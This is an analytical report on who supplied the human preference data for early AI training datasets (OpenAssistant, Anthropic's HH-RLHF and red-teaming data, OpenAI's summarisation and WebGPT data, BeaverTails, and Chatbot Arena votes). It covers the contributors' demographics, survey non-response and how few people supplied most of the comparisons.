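Wikipedia had a similar problem, and researchers estimated how far off its survey was. In 2008 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and a United Nations University institute in Maastricht invited people using the site to answer a survey. Fewer than 13% of the editors who responded were women, and the figure became well known.

Hill and Shaw (2013), in *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited*, noticed that people who only read Wikipedia had answered the survey as well. Among the American adults in that group, 39.9% were women. Within two months the Pew Research Center had surveyed a representative sample of American adults, and about half of the Wikipedia readers in it were women. So the survey on the website had too few women even among readers. Hill and Shaw used the difference to correct the figure for editors:

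1. They combined the American readers from both surveys and kept track of which survey each person came from.
2. They fitted a model that predicted, from gender, age, education and other details in both surveys, how likely a person was to have come from the survey on the website. This prediction is called a propensity score.
3. They gave more weight to the kinds of people who rarely answered the website's survey, since each of them stood in for more people who had stayed silent.
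4. They applied the same weighting to the editors, for whom no representative survey existed.

A version that uses only gender shows how this works. Among the readers who answered, 60.1% were men and 39.9% were women, or about 1.5 men for every woman. The real ratio was close to one to one, so men were about 1.5 times as likely to answer. Among American editors who answered, 17.8% were women. Counting each woman 1.5 times gives 26.7 women for every 82.2 men, or about 25%. Hill and Shaw's full model, which also accounted for the other details, gave 22.7%. For editors worldwide, their estimate rose from 12.7% to 16.1%.

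The correction assumes that gender and the other traits affect an editor's decision to answer the survey in the same way as a reader's. Editors care more about Wikipedia, so women who edit may have needed less persuading to answer than women who only read it. The worldwide estimate also assumes that what holds for Americans holds elsewhere. Hill and Shaw state both assumptions.

Nobody can repeat the procedure for OpenAssistant, because it needs a reliable outside measurement of a group that also answered the project's survey, like Pew's measurement of Wikipedia's readers. No polling firm asked a random sample of adults whether they had visited open-assistant.io, and hardly any would have said yes. The best substitute is to borrow the factor of 1.5 from Wikipedia, which would put the male share of OpenAssistant's volunteers at about 84%. This is only a plausible guess, since an announcement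 on Discord and an invitation on Wikipedia may attract quite different people. But it suggests that an ordinary amount of non-response bias would leave OpenAssistant's volunteers overwhelmingly male, just as most Wikipedia editors were still men after the correction.

### Other projects with mostly male volunteers

Surveys of open-source programmers have found an even smaller share of women. In 2017, GitHub, a site where many programmers share code, surveyed visitors to open-source projects. About 95% of the respondents were men and 3% were women, compared with 89% and 4% for OpenAssistant. The similarity makes OpenAssistant's result more believable, although both surveys relied on people who chose to answer. If women in such communities are less inclined than men to fill in questionnaires about themselves, both surveys would understate their share.

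A project can attract mostly young men without recruiting programmers. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The site required no technical knowledge, was available in ten languages and attracted people from nearly every country. The nearly half a million visitors who filled in an optional questionnaire were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. OpenAssistant's reliance on machine-learning channels may therefore explain only part of the imbalance among its volunteers.

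These surveys count people, but differences in how much each person contributes can skew the data further. *Results of OSM user demographic survey now available* (Geospa_gal, 2018) reports a survey of 326 contributors to OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers build and edit. Men outnumbered women, made many more edits each and spent more time editing. They were also more likely to change what others had mapped, while women preferred to add new features. OpenAssistant's organisers published no breakdown of activity by gender, but as an illustration, if 80% of its contributors were men and each man contributed twice as much as each of the others, men would have supplied 89% of the data. The share of men among the survey's respondents would then match their share of the data but overstate their share of the contributors.

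One reader of the OpenStreetMap results suspected that the differences between men's and women's edits came partly from how people had joined. Many volunteers map at organised events with instructions about what to add, and if women attend these events more often than men, their edits will differ for that reason. Similarly, if the few women who joined OpenAssistant came through a different channel from the men, a difference between their rankings might reflect the channel rather than their gender.

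OpenAssistant's survey can't explain why fewer women volunteer, because the organisers asked about motives only among people who had already joined. For *Mind the Skills Gap*, Hargittai and Shaw (2015) surveyed young American adults, including many who had never edited Wikipedia. Highly skilled men were the most likely to have contributed. Among people with weak internet skills there was no gender gap, because hardly any of them contributed. The gap was therefore among people who had the skills to take part, so making the website easier to use would not by itself have closed it. Because this was a survey rather than an experiment, it can't establish what would have persuaded the skilled women to join.

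The study included no older people. The simplest explanation for OpenAssistant's low median age is that the project recruited through Discord, Reddit and YouTube videos about AI, so people who used none of these may never have heard of it. If so, changing the tasks or the points would not have brought in more older volunteers.

### What the second release added

Kilcher announced in a video on 24 October 2023 that the project was over. Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed* relays the explanation that the team could no longer justify the effort of running the infrastructure and moderating contributions. The last message in the second release dates from 5 November.

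That release added messages but no demographic data. Each message comes with a user ID, a date and a language, but not the contributor's age, gender, country or education. The user IDs aren't linked to answers on the Google Form either, so a reader can count the messages posted under an ID but can't tell whether their author was one of the 270 respondents.

The user ID identifies who wrote a message but not who ranked the answers, and those rankings are the preference comparisons. The site collected several people's rankings of each set of answers, three under its published settings, and merged them with a voting method called ranked pairs. For each pair of answers, this method counts how many people preferred one to the other. It then builds an overall order, starting with the clearest majorities and skipping any result that would contradict the order so far.

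Kilcher and colleagues give an example in which two people rank three answers A, B, C and a third person ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A to C and B to C, and two of the three prefer A to B, so the merged order is A, B, C. The released data include each answer's position in the merged order but not the third person's disagreement. A researcher who knew the age and gender of all 13,500 volunteers still couldn't use the release to check whether women or older people had ranked the answers differently.

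## The paid workers behind Anthropic's dataset and other early open datasets

OpenAssistant accepted anyone who wanted to contribute, whereas organisations that paid for preference comparisons in the early 2020s selected their workers, each in a different way. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, OpenAI's summarisation comparisons and Peking University's BeaverTails all came from fairly small paid workforces. Anthropic and OpenAI asked their workers about age, gender, ethnicity and education.

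### How Anthropic chose its workers

HH-RLHF's contributors chatted with an AI assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. In ordinary conversations they picked the more helpful reply. In "red-teaming" conversations, where their job was to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how they built the workforce:

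1. They invited workers in the United States from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. These workers had to hold its "Masters" qualification, a badge that Amazon gives to people with a good record on the site.
2. They identified the most prolific workers, about 20 people, and read their conversations. Those who wrote varied and sophisticated ones went on a list of "select" workers.
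3. They invited the select workers to a Slack channel, where the researchers announced tasks, discussed hard cases and heard about problems with pay or software.
4. They hired more people on Upwork, a site for freelancers, and vetted them in a similar way.

The select group settled at about 30 people, roughly half from each site, who regularly received the high-priority tasks. A larger general group of Mechanical Turk workers with the same badge worked less regularly, mostly on red-teaming.

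Some accounts call HH-RLHF's workers crowdworkers and others call them contractors because Anthropic hired both kinds. It paid the Upwork workers by the hour, like contractors, and the Mechanical Turk workers by the task. The Turk workers usually made 80–85% of the select group's comparisons in a given week, partly because pay by the task rewards speed. HH-RLHF is therefore mostly crowdwork.

Anthropic chose its select workers by spot-checking their writing, which was easy to do, rather than their judgements. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the AI would also be better at telling which reply was more helpful. They also asked workers to review each other's conversations and considered using a worker's performance as a reviewer to estimate their quality as a conversation writer, but the two matched poorly. The review scores were noisy,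 so the mismatch doesn't refute the guess, but it hardly supports it.

The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 comparisons and found that they agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If every pair had a right answer, and both groups found it independently and equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each was right about three times in four. The sample may have been unusually hard, since Anthropic's reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set. Some of the disagreement may also reflect differences in taste between the researchers and the workers rather than mistakes, because Anthropic largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

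Bai and colleagues had limited evidence for their decision to use only American workers. They had tried international workers, and Turk workers without the badge, and found their work considerably worse, but they say they relied on spot-checks and made no systematic study. The decision left people outside the United States with almost no chance of contributing to the dataset.

### What the workers reported about themselves

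Anthropic sent both groups an anonymous questionnaire, which 115 general workers and 28 select workers answered. The last column below gives rounded US Census Bureau estimates from around 2021. The gender and age figures cover adults, the ethnicity figures cover all residents, and the degree figure covers people aged 25 and over.

| | General workers (115) | Select workers (28) | US population |
|---|---|---|---|
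| Women | 52% | 46% | 51% |
| Aged 18–24 | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Aged 25–44 | 59% | 82% | 34% |
| Aged 45–64 | 37% | 11% | 32% |
| Aged 65 or over | 2% | 0% | 22% |
| White | 82% | 68% | 59% without Hispanic people, 76% with them |
| Black | 9% | 4% | 14% |
| Hispanic | 1% | 4% | 19% |
| Asian | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| College degree or higher | 64% | 71% | 33% |

Both groups were close to evenly split between men and women, but the general group's ages were unusual. None of its 115 respondents was between 18 and 24, while a random sample of adults would have included about 14. The chance of a random sample including none is roughly one in two million. Young adults may not have had time to earn the Masters badge, but the survey can't confirm this. Only two respondents were 65 or older, compared with about 25 expected in a random sample.

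Only one of the 115 respondents chose "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish", compared with about 20 expected from the national share. That share is a little lower among adults than among all residents. There were also fewer Black respondents (ten) and Asian respondents (three) than expected, but with such small counts those gaps are much less certain.

The workers were about twice as likely as the public to have a degree, but the two figures may not count the same degrees. The questionnaire's option was "college degree", while the census figure of 33% counts only bachelor's degrees and above. If some workers chose that option because they had a two-year associate degree, the fair comparison is with just over 40% of the public. About 10% of the general workers had a graduate or professional degree, slightly less than the roughly 13% of Americans aged 25 and over.

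The select group had 28 workers, so each person counts for 3.6 percentage points and the group's percentages need to be read with care. The "11% Asian", for example, is three people. The only clear difference between the two groups is that select workers were younger, with 25 of the 28 under 45. The hires from Upwork may explain this, but the figures don't separate workers by site.

Nearly all the select workers answered, so non-response hardly affects their figures. If the group had exactly 30 members, between 50% and 57% were men, however the two non-respondents would have answered. The select workers got the priority tasks, while the general group mainly did red-teaming. The select column is therefore probably the better guide to who made HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, and the general column is probably the better guide to who made its harmlessness comparisons. Neither column measures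 how much of the data each demographic group supplied.

### One survey in two papers

In August 2022 Anthropic released a related dataset of 38,961 red-teaming conversations, which workers had produced between November 2021 and June 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes the workforce as 324 people in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, and includes a table of demographics for 115 of them.

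This table describes the same 115 people as the one in the HH-RLHF paper. Both list 54 men, 60 women and one non-binary person, and both include 94 white respondents, 29 people aged 25 to 34 and 12 with graduate degrees. Because the tables report a single survey, their agreement is not independent evidence about Anthropic's workers.

The red-teaming paper gives the size of the group, which the HH-RLHF paper does not. The group had 324 people, and 115 of them (35%) responded. The white share of the whole workforce could have been anywhere from 29% to 94%, depending on how many of the people who didn't respond were white.

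The bounds are more informative for the most unusual results. If all 324 people together matched the national Hispanic share, more than a quarter of the 209 who didn't answer would have to be Hispanic, compared with fewer than 1% of those who did. If they matched the national share of 18-to-24-year-olds, nearly a fifth of the nonrespondents would have to be in that age group, compared with none of the respondents. Nonresponse could explain some of the shortage of these groups, but surely not all of it.

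Workers' survey answers can't be matched to their red-teaming conversations. Each released conversation has an anonymous worker number and a label showing whether the worker came from Upwork or Mechanical Turk, so readers can see which conversations are by the same person. The questionnaire was also anonymous, and Ganguli and colleagues say they could not examine whether, for instance, women and men attacked the model differently.

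Anthropic warned workers on the harmfulness task that they might see upsetting material, told them to avoid topics they found too unpleasant, and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. As a result, people who take offence easily probably made fewer of the judgements about which reply was more harmful, though nobody measured this.

### Were white workers only slightly over-represented?

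Ganguli and colleagues write that white people were "slightly over-represented" among their workers, at 79% against a census estimate of 75.8%, but the actual gap was considerably larger than 3.2 percentage points.

The paper's text says 79% of workers were white, but its table gives 82%. The text also says 66% had at least a college degree, where the table gives 64%. Adding the 28 select workers from the HH-RLHF survey to the 115 in the table removes both discrepancies, giving 113 white respondents out of 143 (79%) and 94 with degrees (66%). So the text most likely describes everyone who answered, and the table only the general group.

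The more serious problem is that the benchmark and Anthropic's survey measure race differently. The US census asks about Hispanic origin and race in separate questions, so the 75.8% counted as white includes millions of people who are also Hispanic. Anthropic's survey put "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish" and "White or Caucasian" in a single list. The answers add up to exactly 115, so each person was apparently counted once, and a Hispanic worker who ticked the Hispanic box was not counted as white.

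The census figure for white people who are not Hispanic, about 59%, is the closer match for a list like that. By that figure, white workers were over-represented by about 20 percentage points using the paper's 79%, or 23 using the table's 82%, compared with 3 in the paper's own comparison.

Some Hispanic workers may have ticked "White". If so, the survey had more than one Hispanic respondent, and the right benchmark is between 59% and 76%. It is probably closer to 59%, because most Hispanic Americans choose the Hispanic box when a form lists it beside "White".

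### How later papers misread the survey

Among HH-RLHF's 28 select workers, 68% were white and about 10% were LGBTQ+. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, gives these figures for the dataset's labellers as a whole. In the general group, which had four times as many respondents, 82% were white and about 17% gave a sexual orientation other than heterosexual or unsure.

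*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) makes a larger error. It describes the people behind Anthropic's data and an OpenAI project as overwhelmingly crowdworkers "with Master's degrees and between the ages of 25-34". Of the 143 people who answered Anthropic's survey, 16 had a graduate or professional degree and 40 were in that age group. The mistake about degrees most likely comes from Bai and colleagues' statement that they had invited "master-qualified" workers. The term refers to Amazon's badge, but a reader who doesn't know Mechanical Turk could easily take it for a university degree.

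### Did Surge AI supply any of the data?

In an undated case study, the data-labelling company Surge AI writes that Anthropic used its platform for human feedback. It also praises the HH-RLHF paper as a major advance. A reader would naturally conclude that Surge's workers made the HH-RLHF dataset.

Bai and colleagues, however, name only Mechanical Turk and Upwork as sources of workers, and they don't thank Surge in their acknowledgements. The datasheet for the red-teaming conversations, a standard form that documents where a dataset came from, also lists only those two sites.

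Surge first appears in Anthropic's work later in 2022. For *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) hired ten participants through the company for an experiment in which people answered hard questions with an AI's help. Three of the paper's co-authors worked at Surge. The experiment did not produce preference comparisons for HH-RLHF.

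The clearest statement is in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), which says that Anthropic had worked "primarily with Upwork and MTurk in the past" to collect preference data and compare models. The project reused preference data from that period, and Surge's workers did the new comparison tests. The acknowledgements thank all three companies' workers together for most of the data, which could mislead someone who reads only that section about who did what.

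Surge's account fits this order of events. In its case study, Surge says that Anthropic tried several other platforms, found them lacking, and then turned to Surge. Surge doesn't date the switch or claim credit for any released dataset. It praises Claude 3 in the case study, so it wrote or revised the text in 2024 or later.

The documented sources of HH-RLHF and the red-teaming conversations are Mechanical Turk and Upwork. The word "primarily" leaves room for a small contribution from elsewhere, but no paper identifies Surge as that source. Surge is the documented source of the *Constitutional AI* tests. For later models, the sources are unclear. *Decoding Alignment* quotes Anthropic's description of Claude 3's training, which mentions "several data work platforms" without naming any.

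### OpenAI's summarisation workers

OpenAI's Summarize from Feedback dataset contains 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. To collect these comparisons, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) recruited workers through Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour.

OpenAI screened workers for agreement with its researchers, which Anthropic later chose not to do. New workers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they learned immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, the researchers kept measuring agreement, discussed disagreements in office hours and video calls, and fired the weakest performers.

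Agreement was therefore higher at OpenAI than at Anthropic. On the subset that OpenAI's researchers had labelled most, workers and researchers chose the same summary 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the data used for training, workers and researchers agreed an estimated 73% of the time. Anthropic's figure was 63%. The comparison slightly favours OpenAI, because its workers had kept their jobs partly by agreeing with the researchers. Judging two short summaries of one post is also a narrower task than judging replies in an open-ended conversation.

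Screening of this kind narrows the range of opinion in a dataset, yet Stiennon and colleagues report that leaving out the workers who agreed with them least did not improve the reward model. These workers had all passed the initial screening, so the result might have been different with an unscreened pool. Still, it suggests that a project can keep workers who disagree with its researchers without making the reward model much worse.

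Twenty-one workers answered an optional, anonymous survey, after assurances that it would not affect their jobs. Stiennon and colleagues don't report alongside the results what share of the workforce that was. The published percentages convert back into people:

- **Gender:** 13 women and 8 men.
- **Age:** 9 in their twenties, 5 in their thirties, 5 in their forties and 2 in their fifties. Nobody was 60 or over.
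- **Ethnicity:** 9 white, 5 Southeast Asian, 2 Indigenous, one each East Asian, Middle Eastern and Latinx, and 2 who found no fitting category.
- **Nationality:** 9 Americans, 6 Filipinos, and one person each from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India. These percentages fit 20 answers, so one person probably skipped the question.
- **Education:** 18 with a university degree, 6 of them at master's or doctoral level.

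Stiennon and colleagues describe their workers as varied but "more likely to be White and American". White and American workers were the largest groups, but neither was a majority. The Filipino share is more striking because Anthropic's rules two years later would have excluded all of those workers. There were so few respondents that one person more or less would change any figure by about 5 percentage points.

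### BeaverTails

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a safety dataset from Peking University. It contains 361,903 pairs of answers, each ranked once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The annotators were more than 70 crowdworkers, all with at least a college-level education and proficient English. The description of the annotation process covers only those two traits, which were conditions for the job, and omits the workers' gender, age and nationality.

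A "quality control department" rechecked the team's work and kept in regular contact with the researchers. That sounds more like a labelling company than an open marketplace where people pick up tasks, so "contractors" might be a better word for the workers. The abstract calls their work "expert comparison data", but a college education and good English don't make someone an expert on drugs, terrorism or financial crime, which are among the harms they had to judge.

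In Ji and colleagues' study, workers who judged the same material agreed with each other 62% of the time on helpfulness, 61% on harmlessness, and 82% on the simpler question of whether an answer was safe. These workers were college-educated and supported by a quality department, yet their agreement on helpfulness and harmlessness was close to the roughly 60% found for Anthropic's lightly vetted Turk workers. However, Anthropic measured how often workers agreed with researchers, while Ji and colleagues measured how often workers agreed with each other.

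BeaverTails also relies partly on Anthropic's crowdworkers. Its questions come from more than 28,000 red-teaming prompts, taken from Anthropic's released conversations and one other source. American workers on Mechanical Turk therefore wrote many of the questions, and a different group judged the answers.

### The pools side by side

The paid pools had a much higher proportion of women than OpenAssistant. Men made up between 38% and 54% of respondents in the three paid groups with figures, and 89% of OpenAssistant's. That gap is too large to be explained by who filled in the form, even allowing for poor response rates. The shortage of women came from OpenAssistant's recruitment channels and was not common to all early preference data.

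Paying workers did not attract many older people or people without degrees. Of the 164 people who answered the Anthropic and OpenAI surveys, two reported being 65 or over, an age group that makes up more than a fifth of American adults. BeaverTails required its workers to have degrees.

The surveys used different age bands, so the ages below are only roughly comparable. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

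| Pool | Recruited through | Survey answers | Men | Age | White | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, select workers | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | 28 of about 30 | 54% | 46% under 35 | 68% | 71% |
| HH-RLHF and red-teaming, general workers | Mechanical Turk | 115, from a workforce of 324 | 47% | 25% under 35 | 82% | 64% |
| Summarize from Feedback | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | 21 | 38% | 43% under 30 | 43% | 86% |
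| BeaverTails | – | – | – | – | – | All college-educated |
| OpenAssistant | Discord, YouTube, Reddit | 270 of about 13,500 | 89% | Half aged 26 or under | Not asked | – |

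## How few people supply most of the comparisons

Anthropic's survey tables count each worker once, whether that person made ten comparisons or several thousand. Contribution records show how much each person supplied, and they don't depend on questionnaire responses. Researchers have published rough figures of this kind for three paid collections, and in each one, 50 people or fewer did at least half of the work.

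### Three paid collections

While recruiting for HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 people on Mechanical Turk had made about 80% of the early data, which the researchers used to decide whom to keep. They also report, as a separate figure, that 80% of all their data came from Mechanical Turk.

Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 of some 300 workers made about 80% of the attacks in their red-teaming conversations. There were 38,961 conversations in total, so the busy workers averaged about 620 each and the others about 28. Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so the busy ones made around $1,000 on average and the rest about $50.

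OpenAI used the third collection to train WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and cite what it found. It first hired freelancers through Upwork, then used Surge AI to expand the work (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). Ten people from Upwork supplied about 25% of the data and 46 from Surge about 75%. The top five of these 56 contractors supplied about half of the data.

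WebGPT's data consisted of about 6,200 demonstrations, in which contractors used the browser to answer questions, and 21,500 comparisons between two answers. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 5,100 hours. If the top five contractors did the same mix of tasks as everyone else, they worked about 500 hours each, or three months full-time, and the other 51 averaged about 50 hours. Nakano and colleagues don't report the top five's share of the comparisons alone, which may be higher or lower than their share of all the data.

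### The effective number of contributors

The effective number of contributors, one divided by the sum of squared shares, puts the three collections on the same scale. The exact number requires every person's share, which none of the three papers lists. An upper limit requires only the published figures and the assumption that people did equal work within each group. For WebGPT:

1. The top five made 10% of the data each, and 5 × 0.10² = 0.05.
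2. The other 51 made 0.98% each, and 51 × 0.0098² = 0.0049.
3. The effective number is 1 / 0.0549, or about 18.

Any inequality within a group raises the sum of squares and lowers the effective number. For instance, if the top five had made 20%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 4% of the data, the effective number would be 14.

| Data | Busiest contributors | Average share of each | Average share of each other person | Effective number, at most |
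|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, early data | About 20, with 80% | 4% | Unknown | 31 |
| Red-teaming conversations | About 50 of 324, with 80% | 1.6% | 0.07% | 77 |
| WebGPT | 5 of 56, with 50% | 10% | 1% | 18 |

Bai and colleagues don't say how many people made the other 20% of the early HH-RLHF data, but that number hardly affects the limit, which is 30.9 with 100 such people and 31.25 with a million. Rounding in the 80% figure matters more. The limit is 36 if the 20 workers made 75% of the data, and 28 if they made 85%.

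A later figure for HH-RLHF also shows that the work was unevenly shared. In the select group of about 30 workers, the half from Mechanical Turk made 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week, so the average Turk worker made four to six times as many as the average Upwork worker. Even if everyone within each half did equal work, the group's effective number of contributors would be only 20 to 22.

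These limits matter because people made different choices. WebGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, if a tie against a clear choice counts as half an agreement. That was even with detailed written criteria, whereas Anthropic mostly left its workers to use their own judgement.

Ganguli and colleagues checked whether a few prolific workers had distorted their results. They refitted their analysis with a separate baseline for each worker, and their main findings about which models were harder to attack still held. But this doesn't show that the other 270 or so workers would have judged the same replies more harmful, which matters to anyone using the preference data.

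### OpenAssistant's power users

Kilcher and colleagues plotted the number of contributions per user for OpenAssistant. They write that a small number of "power users" supplied a significant proportion of the dataset, but they don't give a percentage.

Anyone who downloads the OpenAssistant data could work out how few people wrote most of the messages, because each message comes with a user ID. They would first have to remove the 8,576 machine-written messages, since the example message in OpenAssistant's description of the file has a user ID even though a model wrote it. They could not do the same for the rankings, because the file gives those only as an "aggregated user preference".

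Until someone publishes a count, the best substitute is to try out some plausible figures:

- If 15% of the 13,500 volunteers wrote 80% of the messages, as in Anthropic's red-teaming data, the effective number is at most about 3,100.
- If 1% of them, or 135 people, wrote half of the messages, it is at most about 530.

The limit would fall to 77 only if about 50 volunteers had written 80% of the 152,867 human messages, which is 28 messages each per day for the 87 days before the first release's cut-off. A few enthusiasts may have written that many, but it seems unlikely that 50 did. OpenAssistant's messages therefore probably come from a much larger effective number of people than those in any of the paid collections, though most of OpenAssistant's volunteers were men and many were young.

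### Why a few people do so much

Paying workers by the task partly explains this concentration, because it rewards speed, and Bai and colleagues add that Turk workers tended to take on more work. Some red-teamers reused a template, asking the model for an insulting term for something, beginning with a particular letter, and then changing the thing and the letter. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to workers trying to complete as many tasks as they could in the time available.

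One defence of prolific contributors is that a person who judges hundreds of different prompts provides more information than someone who repeats one opinion. Such templates also weaken this defence, because hundreds of variations on one insult provide much less information than hundreds of different prompts.

But pay by the task can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI paid WebGPT's contractors by the hour and that collection has the lowest effective number of the three. The job was hard to learn. Contractors watched a video, read a long instruction document and did a paid trial of a few hours, in which researchers checked their work by hand. After that, OpenAI probably preferred to keep the people it had trained, and they probably preferred to keep doing a job they already knew. Some contractors also left during or soon after the trial.

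Anthropic says it often paid bonuses to Turk workers because they had no hourly wage and would otherwise have lost money when tasks had technical problems. It doesn't mention bonuses for volume, so bonuses don't clearly explain why a few workers supplied most of the comparisons.

Researchers can increase the concentration. Anthropic chose workers for its priority tasks from among its most prolific Turk workers, so a careful worker who had done only a few conversations was unlikely to be noticed. This is sensible when staff time is limited, but it makes early differences in output last.

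Relying on a few people for most of the comparisons may also have affected the prompts. Anthropic discouraged repetition, and Bai and colleagues suspect that people who had done the task many times moved on to more esoteric conversations. If so, the topics in HH-RLHF partly reflect what a few experienced workers had not yet tried.

OpenAssistant neither employed nor paid its volunteers, but its leaderboards rewarded those who kept contributing. The site's published settings limited each volunteer to eight unfinished tasks at a time but included no limit on total tasks.

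By contrast, Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people for Meta's Community Alignment dataset. That is about 65 per person on average, though the average doesn't show how evenly they shared the work.

### What a table of people can hide

A demographic table counts each person once, whether they supplied 1.6% of the data or 0.07%. So it describes the data correctly only if the amount people contribute is unrelated to the trait in the table, or if the differences happen to cancel out.

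In Anthropic's select group, men's share of the workers could differ widely from their share of the comparisons. Of the 28 people who answered the survey, 15 (54%) were men. Suppose that 14 respondents came from each site, that the Turk workers made 82.5% of the comparisons, and that workers from the same site each made the same number. If all 14 Turk workers were men, men made 84% of the comparisons. If only one was, men made 23%. The published table fits both cases because it doesn't separate workers by site.

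In the red-teaming data, the uneven workload adds to the problem of non-response. Only 115 of the 324 workers answered, so all 50 of the busiest may be missing. If they are, the table describes people who made less than a tenth of the attacks. The worst-case bounds on the white share are 29% and 94% for the workforce. For the data, they widen to about 7% and 99%, even if work was divided equally within each group, the 50 busiest and the rest.

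Those cases are extreme, but a moderate distortion can easily arise by chance. Nakano and colleagues report that most of WebGPT's 56 contractors had a degree, but not how many were women. If half were women and half were men, and gender had nothing to do with how much anyone worked, at least four of the top five contributors would still be the same gender about 35% of the time. That gender would then have supplied about 64% of the data or more, even though a table of contractors would show an even split.

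### Which datasets identify their contributors

Researchers could answer most of these questions if datasets included contributor IDs, which need not reveal anyone's name. PRISM and Community Alignment include them, but HH-RLHF and the 19,578 comparisons that OpenAI released from WebGPT do not. For the WebGPT file, Nakano and colleagues list fields for the question, the quotations, the answer and a preference score, but none for who gave the score.

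Anthropic's red-teaming file is a partial exception because it includes worker numbers, which a reader could use to replace the upper limit of 77 with an exact figure. (The numbers run from 0 to 318, which allows for 319 workers, five fewer than the paper's 324. Anthropic removed conversations that might contain personal information, which may have eliminated a few workers entirely.) However, the listed fields include the conversation but not the reply the worker rejected at each step, and the comparisons that Anthropic did release have no worker numbers.

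With contributor IDs, a researcher can also limit how much any one person counts, but that can mean discarding most of the data when a few people supplied so much of it. The less active red-teamers averaged 28 conversations each, and capping everyone at that number would leave at most about 9,100 of the 38,961 conversations.

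## Unpaid voters on Chatbot Arena, Reddit and Stack Exchange

Anthropic and OpenAI knew whom they had hired and could send them a questionnaire. People who vote on Chatbot Arena, Reddit and Stack Exchange mostly came to the site for reasons other than voting, and the preference datasets made from their votes don't include anyone's age, gender or occupation. The only evidence about these voters is indirect and comes from the sites' own descriptions, the languages and subjects of the posts, and surveys of people who use the sites but may never vote.

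### How a vote becomes a comparison

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Only the first two indicate which answer the voter prefers. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that voters picked a winner in 68% of about 129,000 English-language votes from 2024 and 2025.

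Reddit readers vote comments up or down one at a time, rather than choosing between two. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset turns the resulting scores into comparisons, using 18 forums where people ask questions about subjects such as baking, physics and law. Of two comments under the same post, it counts the later one as preferred if it has the higher score. For example, if a comment from 9 a.m. has 40 points and one from 11 a.m. has 60, the later comment is preferred because it scored higher despite having two fewer hours to collect votes. If the scores were reversed, the dataset would leave out the pair, since the earlier comment may have scored higher only because it had been there longer.

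Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the largest of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. Its users also vote on answers one at a time, and the person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted. A widely used dataset from the AI company Hugging Face gives each answer a score of log₂(1 + votes), rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the asker accepted it. An answer with seven votes scores 3, and so does an accepted answer with three votes. The dataset treats the higher-scoring of two answers as the preferred one.

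Each vote on Chatbot Arena came from one person who saw both answers and chose between them, but perhaps nobody made that comparison on Reddit or Stack Exchange. Some readers there may have voted on the first answer and left before the second appeared, and later readers could usually see which answer was already ahead.

### What is known about the Arena's voters

The Arena's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, expected their users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Caoui describes them as researchers, engineers and technically engaged early adopters. The company's *FAQ* lists a broader group of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users". None of the three sources gives figures, so comparing them can't show which is right.

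The company has disclosed numbers only for visitors. *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation*, a press release from January 2026, reports more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries but gives no breakdown by country. Most of these people can't be regular voters. According to Caoui, the site had collected about 4.2 million votes in total by October 2025, two and a half years after it opened, which is less than one vote per monthly user.

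Earlier figures suggest the same. Chiang and colleagues counted about 90,000 voters by January 2024 and more than a million visitors by March, so roughly one visitor in ten had voted. The site also let people chat with a model of their choice without voting. (Their table comparing datasets credits HH-RLHF with 143 users, but that is only the number of workers who answered Anthropic's survey.)

Votes are spread over many more people than in the paid collections. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes cast from 398,059 scrambled network addresses between May 2023 and August 2024. The most active 1% of addresses supplied 22% of the votes. If votes were spread evenly within that 1% and within the other 99%, the effective number of contributors would be about 73,000. The real figure is lower because voting within each group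 was surely uneven, but it would have to be about a thousand times lower to match Anthropic's red-teamers. Addresses also don't correspond exactly to people, since a whole classroom may share one and someone who votes at home and at work has two.

The share of Chatbot Arena conversations in English has fallen. Chiang and colleagues found that 77% of conversations up to January 2024 were in English and 5% in Chinese. In Caoui's data, the English share was 54% by the summer of 2024 and 52% by mid-2025. Language is a poor guide to where voters live, though. An English prompt could come from Ohio, Lagos or Mumbai, and some people write to chatbots in English because they expect better answers.

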